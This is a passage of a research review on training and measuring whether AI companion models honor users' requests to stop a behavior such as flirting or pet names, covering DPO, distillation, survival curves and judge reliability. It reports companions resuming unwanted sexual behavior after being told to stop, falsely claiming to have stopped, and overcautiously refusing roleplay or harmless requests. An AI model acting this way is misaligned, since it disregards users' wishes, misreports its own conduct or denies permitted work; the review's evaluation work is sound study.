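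In the second stage, the model trained on its own output. It worked through new scripted conversations, writing a list of rules and then a reply each time. A program kept the result only if the list was exactly right and the reply followed every current rule and no withdrawn one. About 88% of the attempts passed, which gave 9,920 replies for training.

The training taught the model to keep the list. In conversations with familiar kinds of rules, its list was exactly right for 92% of replies, compared with 0.3% for the untrained model. The trained model's list was right for 51% of replies in a harder, held-out set of conversations, where a third of the kinds of rules were new to it.

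Yet relapse on the held-out conversations rose from 0.130 to 0.246. Faulty lists can't be the main reason, because relapse was just as high on the familiar conversations, where the lists were nearly always right. Having lists at all didn't cause the increase either, since a version trained on the same kind of conversations without them relapsed at a rate of 0.277. Even training on single requests alone raised the rate to 0.164.

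Varshney and Yadav's explanation is that the program removed replies that followed withdrawn rules, so the training data contained none marked as wrong. It did contain thousands of replies that followed rules, and the model seems to have learned to follow rules more readily, including withdrawn ones. The second model they trained, Qwen2.5-7B, didn't get worse, but its relapse rate fell only from 0.230 to 0.220.

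### Training on pairs of replies

The third stage is preference training, which shows the model two replies to the same conversation, one marked better and one worse. The older way to do this is to train a separate reward model to predict which replies people prefer, and then train the language model to earn high rewards. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train on the pairs directly, without a separate reward model. Their method is known as DPO, and its loss, the number that training tries to make small, is for one pair:

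Loss = −log σ( β log [π(*w* | *x*) / π₀(*w* | *x*)] − β log [π(*l* | *x*) / π₀(*l* | *x*)] )

- *x* is the conversation so far, *w* is the better reply and *l* is the worse one.
- π(*w* | *x*) is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole reply *w* after the conversation *x*.
- π₀ is the same probability according to a frozen copy of the model from before this stage.
- β sets how strongly the training holds the model to the frozen copy. Varshney and Yadav used 0.1.
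- σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

The logarithms are natural, and the full loss is the average over all pairs.

Suppose a user asks for answers in capitals, cancels the request, and then asks for a sentence about Lisbon. The better reply is "Lisbon is a hilly city on the Tagus," and the worse one is the same sentence in capitals. Before training, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both fractions are 1, both logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log σ(0) = −log 0.5, or about 0.69.

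Suppose some training has made the better reply 20 times as likely as before and the worse one 400 times less likely. The logarithms of these changes are 3.0 and −6.0. Their difference is 9.0, and multiplying by β gives 0.90. Since σ(0.90) is 0.71, the loss is now 0.34. DPO weights each pair by 1 minus this σ value, so the pair's weight in further training has fallen from 0.50 to 0.29. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the model still gets wrong.

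The loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms. It would also be 0.34 if the better reply became 20 times *less* likely and the worse one 160,000 times less likely, although the model would then be less likely to write either. To guard against this, Varshney and Yadav added a second term to the loss that rewards the model for making the better reply likely.

The training pairs, each made up of a worse and a better reply, came from the model's own output. In about 70% of them, the worse reply followed a withdrawn rule, and the better one, from the same point in the conversation, passed every check. In the rest, the worse reply broke a current rule. Training on the 931 pairs took 59 steps and 17 minutes on two graphics processors.

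Relapse fell from 0.246 to 0.094 on the held-out conversations and from 0.258 to 0.042 on the familiar ones. The lists of rules became no more accurate, so the improvement came from the model following them better. Most of the improvement, however, only reversed the harm done by the first two stages. Compared with the original Llama, held-out relapse fell by only 3.6 percentage points, from 0.130 to 0.094. When Varshney and Yadav repeated the training with a different random seed, the reduction was 2.6 points, which could be chance. The improvement was clearer for Qwen2.5-7B, where relapse fell from 0.230 to 0.144.

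They didn't report applying DPO to the original model. That is worth trying because it might reduce relapse without the harm from the earlier stages.

### Which pairs matter

Varshney and Yadav also repeated the third stage with different pairs. These are the results on the held-out conversations:

| Pairs used in the third stage | Relapse | Retention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.246 | 85.3% |
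| The same pairs with half of the labels swapped | 0.242 | 84.9% |
| Only pairs about current rules | 0.284 | 88.1% |
| Only pairs about withdrawn rules | 0.142 | 82.7% |
| Both kinds | 0.094 | 83.4% |

Swapping half of the labels that marked the better reply removed the benefit, so the improvement came from the labels and not from extra training on these conversations. Training on pairs about current rules made the model follow more of them but also made it more likely to keep following withdrawn ones, while pairs about withdrawn rules had the opposite effects. Training on both kinds of pairs produced the least relapse, though this may be partly because it used about 40% more pairs and training steps than training on the withdrawn-rule pairs alone.

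When a user objects to flirting, the ban is a current rule, so pairs about current rules are more relevant. This evidence suggests that training on such pairs should help a little, but it may also make the model apply the ban too strongly and stiffly refuse a user who later invites the flirting back. A developer would need pairs of both kinds to teach a model to follow a ban and to stop following it when the user lifts it.

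### What the training costs

Training lowered Llama's score on IFEval, a standard test of following instructions in a single message, from 72.5% to 66.0%. This 6.5-point drop was well over the 2-point limit that Varshney and Yadav had set in advance. Nearly all of it came before DPO, since the score had already fallen to 66.7% after the second stage. They suggest mixing general instruction data into the training but haven't tested this.

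They did test blending the original and trained models by setting each weight partway between its original and trained values, which needs no further training.

| Distance toward the trained model | Relapse | Retention | Conversations with no error | IFEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% (original) | 0.130 | 79.9% | 29.0% | 72.5% |
| 50% | 0.152 | 88.5% | 41.3% | 70.6% |
| 75% | 0.125 | 85.7% | 39.7% | 68.6% |
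| 100% (trained) | 0.094 | 83.4% | 37.0% | 66.0% |

The half-and-half blend keeps most of the original model's general ability and has the highest retention and the most conversations without an error, but it loses the reduction in relapse. An operator whose users mainly object to unrequested habits might well prefer it, since a ban that lapsed would bother those users more than an old request for bullet points that stayed in effect.

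Preference training may also make a model less likely to revise its earlier answers. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) used a conversation test, scored on a ten-point scale, in which the second message often asks for a change to the first answer. The original Llama-3.1 scored 1.04 points lower on the second answer than on the first. After DPO the drop was 1.48, and with the paper's DPO variants it reached 1.78. The paper suggests that contrasting two replies teaches a model to commit to its first position. But ordinary supervised training produced a drop of 1.45, so the contrast can't explain most of the change.

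### Learning from a cleaner conversation

A model often does better when it reads a clean statement of the task than when it reads a messy conversation. Several methods use the model's behavior on the clean input as the training example, so they don't need people to write or rate replies.

Chen and colleagues call their method Intent-OPSD. It uses two copies of the same model. The teacher, which stays frozen, reads one message stating only the task in force. If the user considered two bags of onions and rejected the idea, the teacher's message mentions only four bags. The student reads the whole conversation, including the rejected idea, and writes an answer. At each position in that answer, both copies calculate probabilities for the next word, or piece of a word, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. For an answer of *n* words, the loss is

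Loss = (1 / *n*) × Σ JS(*Sₜ*, *Tₜ*), for *t* = 1 to *n*

Here *Sₜ* and *Tₜ* are the student's and the teacher's probabilities at position *t*. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two agree and grows as they differ. To calculate it, let *M* be the average of the two sets of probabilities:

JS(*S*, *T*) = ½ Σ *S* log(*S* / *M*) + ½ Σ *T* log(*T* / *M*)

Each sum runs over every possible next word. Suppose the next word is the number of bags, and the teacher gives "4" a probability of 0.95 and "2" a probability of 0.05. If the student gives them 0.60 and 0.40, the divergence is 0.097. If training moves the student to 0.90 and 0.10, the divergence falls to 0.005. The student learns from every word this way, whereas a DPO pair only shows which whole reply is better.

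Average accuracy rose by 10.8 points across four models with 7 to 26 billion weights. Chen and colleagues also tried ordinary supervised training, in which the model imitated the teacher's correct answers.

| Conversation | Before training | Supervised training | Intent-OPSD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 46.1% | 55.6% | 59.4% |
| Neutral questions | 42.7% | 51.8% | 55.6% |
| Accepted change | 41.0% | 43.0% | 50.9% |
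| Rejected change | 31.5% | 39.1% | 38.6% |
| Average | 40.3% | 47.4% | 51.1% |

Intent-OPSD did less well than its average suggests on rejected changes, the closest of these cases to a stop request. There it did no better than supervised training, and Qwen3-8B's accuracy on math problems with a rejected change fell from 37.9% to 23.3%. The largest gain came in conversations where the user never changed anything. As a result, the gap between conversations with a rejected change and those with no change grew from 14.6 points to 20.9. The training mostly taught the models to put together a task given in pieces, and less to ignore an idea the user had rejected.

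*Breaking Contextual Inertia* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a similar idea with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers that it finds by trial. The model received a higher reward when the original model would probably have given the same final answer to a single message with all the correct information. In some of the training conversations, users corrected earlier details. The method outperformed standard fine-tuning, but it also dealt with tasks that have right answers, such as math and code, where a developer can easily write that single message.

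For a companion, the clean version might be the same scene with a character description that leaves out the flirting. The teacher would show how Theo talks when he isn't described as flirtatious, and the student would learn to talk that way after a stop request. An advantage is that nobody would have to define flirting. But a person or another model would have to work out from each conversation what the user currently wants. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that natural conversations would require this. The method would also fail if fine-tuning had made the teacher flirt even with a neutral description.

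Wan and colleagues targeted the influence of a model's earlier replies more directly. In their Context Preference Learning, an agent chooses one action after reading its full history and another after reading only the last six rounds. When the two actions differ, DPO trains the agent to prefer the short-history action. They don't check whether that action is better, but assume that the long history makes the agent copy itself.

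Training on about 1,000 pairs from each of eight simulated settings raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 68.9 to 72.5 when the software regularly cleared old history, and from 54.4 to 59.0 when it kept everything. The diagonal attention pattern, which Wan and colleagues associate with copying, weakened by about 11%. Llama-3.1-8B's score rose only from 59.2 to 59.8 with clearing and fell slightly with the full history.

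If this method were applied to a chat in which the user objected ten replies ago, the short history would omit the objection, and the "better" reply might be the more flirtatious one. To prevent this, a developer would have to keep the stop request in both versions and shorten only the replies before it. Even then, the method would address only persona momentum, because the character description is the same in both versions.

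### Training a model to avoid a topic

*Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (2024) comes closer to addressing unrequested behavior. In it, Castricato, Lile and colleagues trained models to avoid a subject named in the system prompt, the "pink elephant", and to talk about a specified alternative. The two might be competing brands, such as Nike and Adidas. The model brings up the forbidden subject because it fits the discussion, not because anyone has given a standing instruction to discuss it.

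The training data came from 162,000 generated conversations in which the chatbot mentioned a subject it had been told to avoid. A language model criticized the last reply in each conversation and rewrote it without the mention. Each DPO pair used the rewrite as the better reply and the original as the worse one, so the two replies answer the same message and differ mainly in whether they mention the subject.

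The table gives the share of replies that mentioned the forbidden subject, as judged by GPT-4, in conversations designed to lead toward it:

| Model | No ban | Ban in the system prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenHermes-13B, original | 34% | 34% |
| OpenHermes-13B, trained | 34% | 15% |
| OpenHermes-7B, original | 33% | 36% |
| OpenHermes-7B, trained | 34% | 17% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 13% |

When there was no ban, the trained models mentioned the subject as often as before, so they had learned to avoid it on request without avoiding it in general. The test used pairs of subjects that hadn't appeared in training, which means the models learned more than a list of forbidden names. A companion model needs both abilities, because it should stop flirting with a user who objects but continue with one who enjoys it, and it should also drop behaviors that its developers didn't think to include in training.

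The trained models still broke about one ban in six, even though the test was easier than most stop requests. The operator set the ban at the start, and Castricato and colleagues cut each conversation at the chatbot's first mention of the banned subject. The models therefore never had to stop doing something they had already done for many replies.

### Whether the methods would work for flirting

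None of these studies trained a model to stop unwanted social behavior, but parts of their approach should transfer.

Castricato and colleagues' results suggest that a model can learn to suppress a habit when someone asks and keep it otherwise. Varshney and Yadav's results suggest that training must include examples of the failure marked as wrong. Both findings should apply to pet names, which a program can detect almost as easily as capital letters.

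Training a model to drop a broader behavior is harder. The Maoxiang user whose companion turned every topic toward sex also told Chen and Hiniker that the companion kept accusing her of being unfaithful because a male student had sat next to her. A user could ask for that jealousy to stop, but no list of words would identify it, because the same sentence might be a joke in one conversation and an accusation in another.

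A developer would therefore need a judge to label the replies, and judges make mistakes. In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on failures from simulated companion conversations. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its alarms that are correct with the share of cases it catches, was 64 out of 100 for sexual misconduct and only 24 for disregard of the user. Some of these errors may be harmful replies it put in the wrong category. Another model, which judged whole conversations for one specified behavior, agreed closely with human raters, so it probably helps to tell the judge exactly what the user asked to stop.

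Wrong labels weaken the training. If 20 pairs in 100 have their labels reversed, 80 train the model in the right direction and 20 in the opposite direction, leaving roughly the effect of 60 correctly labeled pairs. With 50 reversed, no effect remains, as Varshney and Yadav found. Rewriting a reply to add or remove the behavior, as Castricato and colleagues did, would avoid many labeling errors because the developer knows what changed.

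Even training on well-labeled examples can't help a model honor a request that the software has dropped from its context. The effect of the training may also fade if the company later rewards the model for long conversations or for staying in character.

### What the training pairs would look like

Both replies in a pair should follow the same conversation. Many of those conversations should contain a long run of the unwanted behavior before the stop request, so that the model practices dropping a behavior that its own earlier replies reinforce. Others should continue for ten or twenty replies without the behavior after the request, then reach a point where the model is likely to resume it, so that the training covers relapse as well as immediate failure.

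The invented pairs below use Theo, the interview coach, and a villain in an adventure story:

| Situation | Better reply | Worse reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user has just asked Theo to stop using pet names | A warm practice question without one | "Next question, gorgeous." |
| The same request, fifteen replies later, when the user shares good news | Warm congratulations | "I'm so proud of you, darling." |
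| The same request | Theo continues the rehearsal in his usual voice | The model drops Theo and says it can't take part in roleplay |
| The user has never objected to pet names and enjoys them | A playful reply in character | A cold, formal reply |
| The user banned pet names and now invites them back | A playful reply in character | A reminder that pet names aren't allowed |
| The user's heroine shouts "Stop! Let go of me" in a scene the user is steering | The villain holds on and the story continues | The model apologizes and ends the scene |
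| The heroine says the same line, and the user adds in double parentheses that they want the scene to end | The model ends the scene | The villain holds on |
| The heroine says the line, and it's unclear whether the user also means it | The model pauses and asks once | The villain holds on |

Without the fourth and fifth rows, a model could do well by never using pet names at all. The third row guards against overshooting.

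The last three rows matter most for roleplay. If "stop" were always a real request in the training data, the model would learn to break off the scene whenever the word appeared, and if it were always dialogue, the model would learn to ignore people who mean it. When the same line appears in different contexts, the model has to rely on the double parentheses, who is speaking, and what the user has said outside the story. These pairs should also include users who step out of the story without marking it, because people who are upset may not remember the convention.

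Real conversations would be useful training data, but their transcripts can be misleading. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* describes a Character.AI user who tells the bot to stop something and then deletes the message. In the saved transcript, the character changes for no visible reason. To train on the request that explains the change, a company would need to keep the deleted message, which it should do only with the user's permission.

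## Measuring compliance across long conversations

Users can have very different experiences with two companions that have the same failure rate. Suppose that after a stop request, companion A continues the unwanted behavior in every reply to one user in ten and never repeats it with the others, while companion B repeats it in one reply out of ten with every user. Both have a failure rate of 10%, but most of A's users never see the behavior again, while nearly all of B's users soon do.

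A sound test would therefore record several things about each conversation:

| Question | Measure |
| --- | --- |
| Does the next reply comply? | Share of conversations with an immediate failure |
| How long does compliance last? | Number of replies before the first relapse |
| How often does the behavior return? | Share of all later replies that show it |
| Is the model's claim to have stopped true? | Share of such claims that the same reply or a later one contradicts |
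| Does the model drop more than the user asked? | Loss of other traits, compared with a conversation without the request |

A model that never claims to have stopped can't make a false claim, so testers should also report how many claims there were. To catch overshooting, they have to score the traits the user wanted to keep. In their villain roleplays, Ghate and colleagues scored every reply for menace and staying in character as well as for respecting the player's safety signals. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to leave the story, which would have looked like success if they had scored only its response to the signals.

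### Choosing a baseline

To decide which cancelled rules to count for relapse, Varshney and Yadav had the untrained model do the same tasks with no rules. They excluded one kind of rule, the ban on a particular word, because the model satisfied it by chance more than 10% of the time. The model satisfied each of the other 17 kinds less than 5% of the time. They acknowledge that this exclusion understates relapse for rules that are easy to satisfy by accident.

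The 10% limit doesn't work for flirting. If a companion flirts in 60% of its replies by default, the limit would exclude flirting from the test, even though it is the behavior users complain about. The limit helps show whether a cancelled instruction caused the output, but after a ban on flirting, every flirtatious reply breaks the ban, whatever caused it.

A baseline is still useful for working out what the request achieved. The natural choice is the same conversation without the stop request:

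Reduction = 1 − (rate with the request / rate without it)

Suppose Theo, a character on an app, flirts in 60% of replies when the user hasn't asked him to stop and 15% when the user has, a reduction of 75%. A gruff sea captain on the same app goes from 5% to 4%, a reduction of 20%. Theo responded much more to the request, even though his user still sees more flirting than the captain's does.

The comparison also helps separate the request's effects from changes that would have happened anyway, such as a persona fading. Overshooting needs the same check, because models can start refusing more even when nobody has asked them to stop anything. In *Persistent Personas?*, models playing characters refused more harmless requests as persona-centered conversations went on.

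Replacing the stop request with a neutral message of similar length is better than deleting it, because replacement keeps the conversation's layout the same. Zhu used this kind of replacement to measure the effect of single requirements in coding conversations. When Zhu compared it with deletion, the two methods agreed no better than chance, though the comparison covered only ten requirements.

### How small risks add up

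If every reply has the same probability *p* of a relapse, and the replies are independent, the probability of at least one relapse in *n* replies is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Risk per reply | 10 replies | 50 replies | 200 replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 63% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 98% |

A model with a 2% risk of repeating the behavior in each reply would pass a five-reply test about 90% of the time, yet 64% of users would see the behavior return within 50 replies.

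A test with no relapses doesn't rule out a low relapse rate. Qwen3-Max never relapsed in Zhu's 600 programs, but a model with a true rate of 0.5% would still have a clean run of that length about 5% of the time (0.995⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Under the "rule of three", after *n* trials without an event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. If a companion relapsed in 0.5% of replies, 63% of users would see a relapse within 200 replies. This is only an illustration, because Zhu's figure is a rate per program, with one program per conversation, and not a rate per reply. To show with the same confidence that 95% of 200-reply chats stay clean, a test would need about 11,700 replies without a relapse.

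These calculations assume that the risk is the same in every reply and doesn't depend on what came before. Suppose instead that nine conversations in ten carry no risk and the tenth carries a risk of 20% per reply. The average is still 2%, but only 10% of users have seen a relapse after 50 replies, not 64%. The assumption can also understate the risk. If the software removes the stop request at reply 300, a 50-reply test won't detect any relapses that follow.

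### Survival curves

A survival curve, a tool from medical statistics, doesn't require a constant risk. It shows the share of conversations that have not yet relapsed after each reply. The usual way to calculate it is the Kaplan–Meier formula, which also handles conversations that end early:

S(*t*) = Π (1 − *dᵢ* / *nᵢ*), for every reply *i* up to *t*

Here *dᵢ* is the number of conversations whose first relapse is at reply *i*, and *nᵢ* is the number still running without a relapse just before that reply.

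Suppose 10 of 100 conversations relapse in the first reply, so S(1) is 0.90. Another 20 then end without a relapse. At reply 6, 7 of the remaining 70 relapse, so S(6) = 0.90 × (1 − 7/70) = 0.81. Counting the 20 early endings as successes would give 0.83, and excluding them would give 0.79.

The formula assumes that conversations that ended early would have gone like the others had they continued. This is doubtful with real users, who may leave when the character's tone starts to change. Scripted tests avoid the problem by running every conversation to the same length.

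Other researchers use this approach for different failures. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) applies the formula to conversations of up to ten turns, counting the first reply with a low safety score as the failure. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) follows agents for up to 20 steps and also reports the area under the curve, which is the average number of steps before the event within that limit. For stop requests, this would give an easily understood figure, such as an average of 38 replies out of 50 before the behavior returns.

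There is evidence that the risk does change during a conversation. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) found this for models that contradict themselves under adversarial questioning, with sudden shifts in the conversation much more dangerous than gradual ones. Results from Liao and colleagues suggest something similar for companions. They had ten models play companions in seven-turn conversations with a simulated user who pushed for a particular harmful behavior. The models failed in 28.1% of conversations on average. The researchers also report when the first failures came, which is enough for a rough survival table:

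| Replies | First failures per 100 conversations | Conversations still clean | Risk per reply in clean conversations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.6 | 95.4 | 4.6% |
| 2–3 | 11.3 | 84.1 | 6.1% |
| 4–5 | 7.8 | 76.3 | 4.7% |
| 6–7 | 4.5 | 71.9 | 3.0% |

Liao and colleagues conclude that longer interactions carry more risk. The total number of failures rises with length, but after the third reply, the risk in each further reply falls. Pooling the models probably explains some of this decline. Qwen3-32B failed in 57.9% of the seven-turn conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 5.4%, so the conversations that had no failure after five replies came mostly from the safer models.

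The table also shows why extrapolating is dangerous. If the risk stayed at 3.0%, about 20 of the 100 conversations would still be clean at reply 50, compared with only about 5 at 6.1%, and a seven-turn test can't establish which rate is closer to the truth.

A survival curve ends at the first relapse, so it can't show whether the model returns to compliance. Zhu avoided survival analysis for this reason. Plotting a second curve, with the share of conversations that show the behavior at each reply, helps distinguish a companion that slips once at reply 3 from one that resumes flirting for good at reply 3. The two look the same on a survival curve.

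### Judging the replies

A program is the simplest way to judge compliance, and it applies the same rule every time. Zhu audited the program that detects relapses in RELAPSE-Code by labeling all 82 outputs it had flagged, 60 that mentioned the cancelled function legitimately, and 40 with no trace of the function. Zhu's labels confirmed 78 of the 82 flags, and misleading comments caused Zhu to miss the other four relapses. A second rater agreed with Zhu on 92% of the outputs, and all 15 disagreements were about whether an output could be judged.

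With the human misses corrected, every flag the program raised was right. However, Zhu settled the disputes by looking for the function's definition, which is also how the program decides, so the perfect score isn't independent confirmation. Another audit compared human ratings with the results of programs that check whether code meets its requirements. The raters agreed with these checkers on all 713 samples that the software could read. The other 49 were badly formatted, and the checkers counted them as failures even where the raters saw code that complied.

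A program that checks for pet names might wrongly flag "I won't call you sweetheart again" and miss "my little star". Flirting is even harder to detect, and researchers usually have another language model judge it.

The choice of model matters a great deal. Liao and colleagues compared three candidate judges with human labels on 390 conversations, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

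Here *pₒ* is the share of conversations on which the two agree, and *pₑ* is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each finds a failure. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Judge | Kappa, all conversations | Kappa, Gemini 3.8 Flash as the companion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.84 | 0.49 |
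| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.11 |

Gemini 3.8 Flash seldom failed as a companion. GPT-4o found failures in 5.5% of its conversations and the human raters in 4.7%, but the kappa of 0.11 means that they mostly flagged different ones. A judge like this could get the average failure rate right and still put the first relapse in the wrong conversation. GPT-4o and the raters agreed on about 91% of the conversations because most were plainly fine. This is why raw agreement is hard to interpret by itself, including the 84% that *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) reports for human and model labels of Replika's replies.

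The longer a chat runs, the more likely it is to produce at least one false alarm, just as it is more likely to contain a relapse. Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma (2026), in *AICompanionBench*, tested 20 models as judges of 2,123 Replika conversations that users had posted on Reddit. On the 465 harmless conversations, the false-alarm rate ranged from 3% for a small Qwen3 model to 90% for Mistral Medium 3. If a judge wrongly flagged 3% of clean replies, it would report a relapse in 78% of 50-reply chats that had none. The small Qwen3 model also wasn't a good judge overall, since it put only 53% of the conversations in the right category.

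People therefore need to check the replies that a judge marks as first relapses, though human judgments are also imperfect. In the Pluralistic Behavior Suite, which tests whether models follow an operator's rules, Varshney and colleagues found agreement (kappa) of 0.73 between two experienced annotators and 0.51 between the annotators and the model judge. In *AICompanionBench*, one annotator labeled the conversations and then revised the labels after seeing the models' answers, which may have made the models look more accurate than they were.

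### Predicting a relapse

Zhu also built a probe that estimates the risk of a relapse in advance. The probe has the model write the program repeatedly, both with a given requirement in the prompt and with neutral text in its place, and counts how often the output meets the requirement. It stops sampling when the pattern is clear enough, after about 21 samples on average.

The probe's estimates predicted later relapses with an AUROC of 0.897. This is the probability that a randomly chosen conversation with a relapse received a higher risk score than a randomly chosen one without, so guessing would score 0.5. The result comes from 134 coding conversations with one small model. Using the probe on a single task took about 15 times as much computation as the ordinary answer.

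Generating many replies from the same point in a conversation takes a lot of compute for a chat product but is reasonable for a test. If Theo's first reply after a request to stop using pet names contains none, testers could generate 20 alternative replies from that point. If four of them contain a pet name, the first reply complied partly by luck.

### What existing benchmarks offer

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests models for behavior such as flattery, claims to have feelings, and attempts to prolong a chat. The researchers released a set of opening messages in May 2026 and later added 229 real ChatGPT conversations of two to five turns. At each user message, the tested model reads the real conversation so far and writes its own reply. The best model, Grok-4.7, broke at least one requirement in 39% of these conversations. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked fifth on the opening messages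 but eleventh in the longer conversations, so a single-message test can misrepresent how a model behaves later in a conversation.

The benchmark's great strength is its use of real user messages. But the earlier replies are always ChatGPT's, so the test can't show whether a model continues its own habit or whether one relapse leads to another. Huang and colleagues also chose the conversations for violations of their design code, not because the user had objected to anything.

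A previous search of WildChat, a public collection of 3.2 million conversations with ChatGPT, used a cheap model to screen the messages and stronger models to check what was left. The same method could be adapted to find messages in which people tell ChatGPT to stop doing something, which would give researchers realistic wording and a record of what happened next.

The Pluralistic Behavior Suite (Varshney et al., 2025) has longer conversations, in which a simulated user adapts to the model's replies and has up to seven turns to get it to break one of the operator's rules. A rule counted as broken if the user succeeded in any of five conversations. GPT-4o broke 25.1% of the rules and Qwen3-8B broke 84.4%. If the conversations were independent, GPT-4o's figure would correspond to a failure rate of only about 5.6% per conversation.

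Conversation length alone caused few violations in their tests. When a few permitted requests came before a forbidden one, with no adaptive pressure, the six models broke the rules in 0.1% to 7.9% of cases. The tests also differ from a stop request because their simulated user wants the rule broken, while someone who says "stop flirting" wants it kept, and the pressure to break it comes from the persona or the model's training. Each attempt ends at the first clear violation, so the test can't measure how often a behavior returns.

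Benchmarks for AI companions partly fill this gap. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) uses 368 prompts to test whether a model encourages companionship or maintains boundaries, but the model sets those boundaries, not the user. *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (2025) includes 18 prompts on consent and boundary violations. Its conversations last only one round, so they can't show whether a model resumes a behavior after stopping.

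The benchmark from Liao and colleagues defines sexual misconduct to include continuing after the user expresses discomfort, refuses or asks the companion to stop. The category also covers unwanted first advances and sexual conversations involving minors, so its failure rate doesn't measure ignored stop requests alone. The results also depend heavily on which model simulates the user. On the same scenarios, the average failure rate was 5.1% with GPT-4o mini as the simulated user and 18.7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Liao and colleagues chose Gemini for the main tests because it exposed the most failures, which is sensible for a stress test but makes the figures a poor guide to everyday use.

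*AICompanionBench* also treats a refusal or a request to stop as a sign that a sexual advance was unwanted. In one example from its instructions to the judges, the companion kisses the user, the user says "STOP", and the companion agrees, but the correct label is still sexual behavior. That label makes sense for detecting unwanted advances, but a test of stop requests has to distinguish this companion from one that carries on.

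### A protocol for stop requests

A practical test could give Theo a description in which pet names, flirting and stories about his cat are equally prominent. The cat serves as a harmless comparison. In each conversation, the user would ask Theo to stop one of these. The testers would then check whether he keeps the others and still helps with the interview practice. (Dropping pet names after a ban on flirting is reasonable and shouldn't count as overshooting.)

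The user should ask the model to stop after two replies in some conversations and after thirty in others, to show whether a longer history of the behavior makes it harder to stop. The user should make the request only once, in the same words each time, and not comment on relapses, because every complaint would be another stop request. Each conversation should then run for 50 more replies. At replies 10, 25 and 45, the user could share good news that invites a warm response but not a romantic one. A smaller set of conversations should continue past the point where the product first shortens the conversation history. The testers should save the model's full input for every reply, so that they can tell whether the model ignored the request or the request was missing from its input.

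The test needs several controls:

- conversations with a neutral message in place of the stop request
- conversations in which the user repeats the request just before reply 45, to show whether the original had lost its influence
- conversations in which the user invites the flirting back at reply 40, to show whether the model can lift the ban

A simulated user would pursue the same goals in every version of the conversation, and a few runs with a different simulator would show how much the results depend on the choice of simulator. The judge should receive a description of the behavior to look for, but no information about whether the user had asked for it to stop. Two people should check every first relapse the judge reports, along with a random sample of the replies it passed.

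With 200 conversations in each version, a relapse rate of 30% would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. If none of the conversations had a relapse, the true rate could still be 1.5%. Replies within a conversation influence each other, so 200 conversations of 50 replies aren't 10,000 independent trials. The testers should calculate uncertainty from the number of conversations.

Here is what a report on flirting might contain, with invented results:

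| Figure | With the stop request | With the neutral message |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Next replies that flirt | 6% | 62% |
| Conversations without flirting through reply 10 | 81% | 0% |
| Conversations without flirting through reply 50 | 48% | 0% |
| Flirtatious replies, out of all 50 | 4% | 58% |
| Claims to have stopped that proved false | 61 of 120 | None made |
| Replies that mention the cat | 11% | 12% |
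| Replies that refuse to continue the roleplay | 1% | 1% |

In this example, the request removes about 93% of the flirting without making Theo drop the cat or the roleplay. But 52% of users see the flirting again within 50 replies, and about half of the model's assurances turn out to be false.
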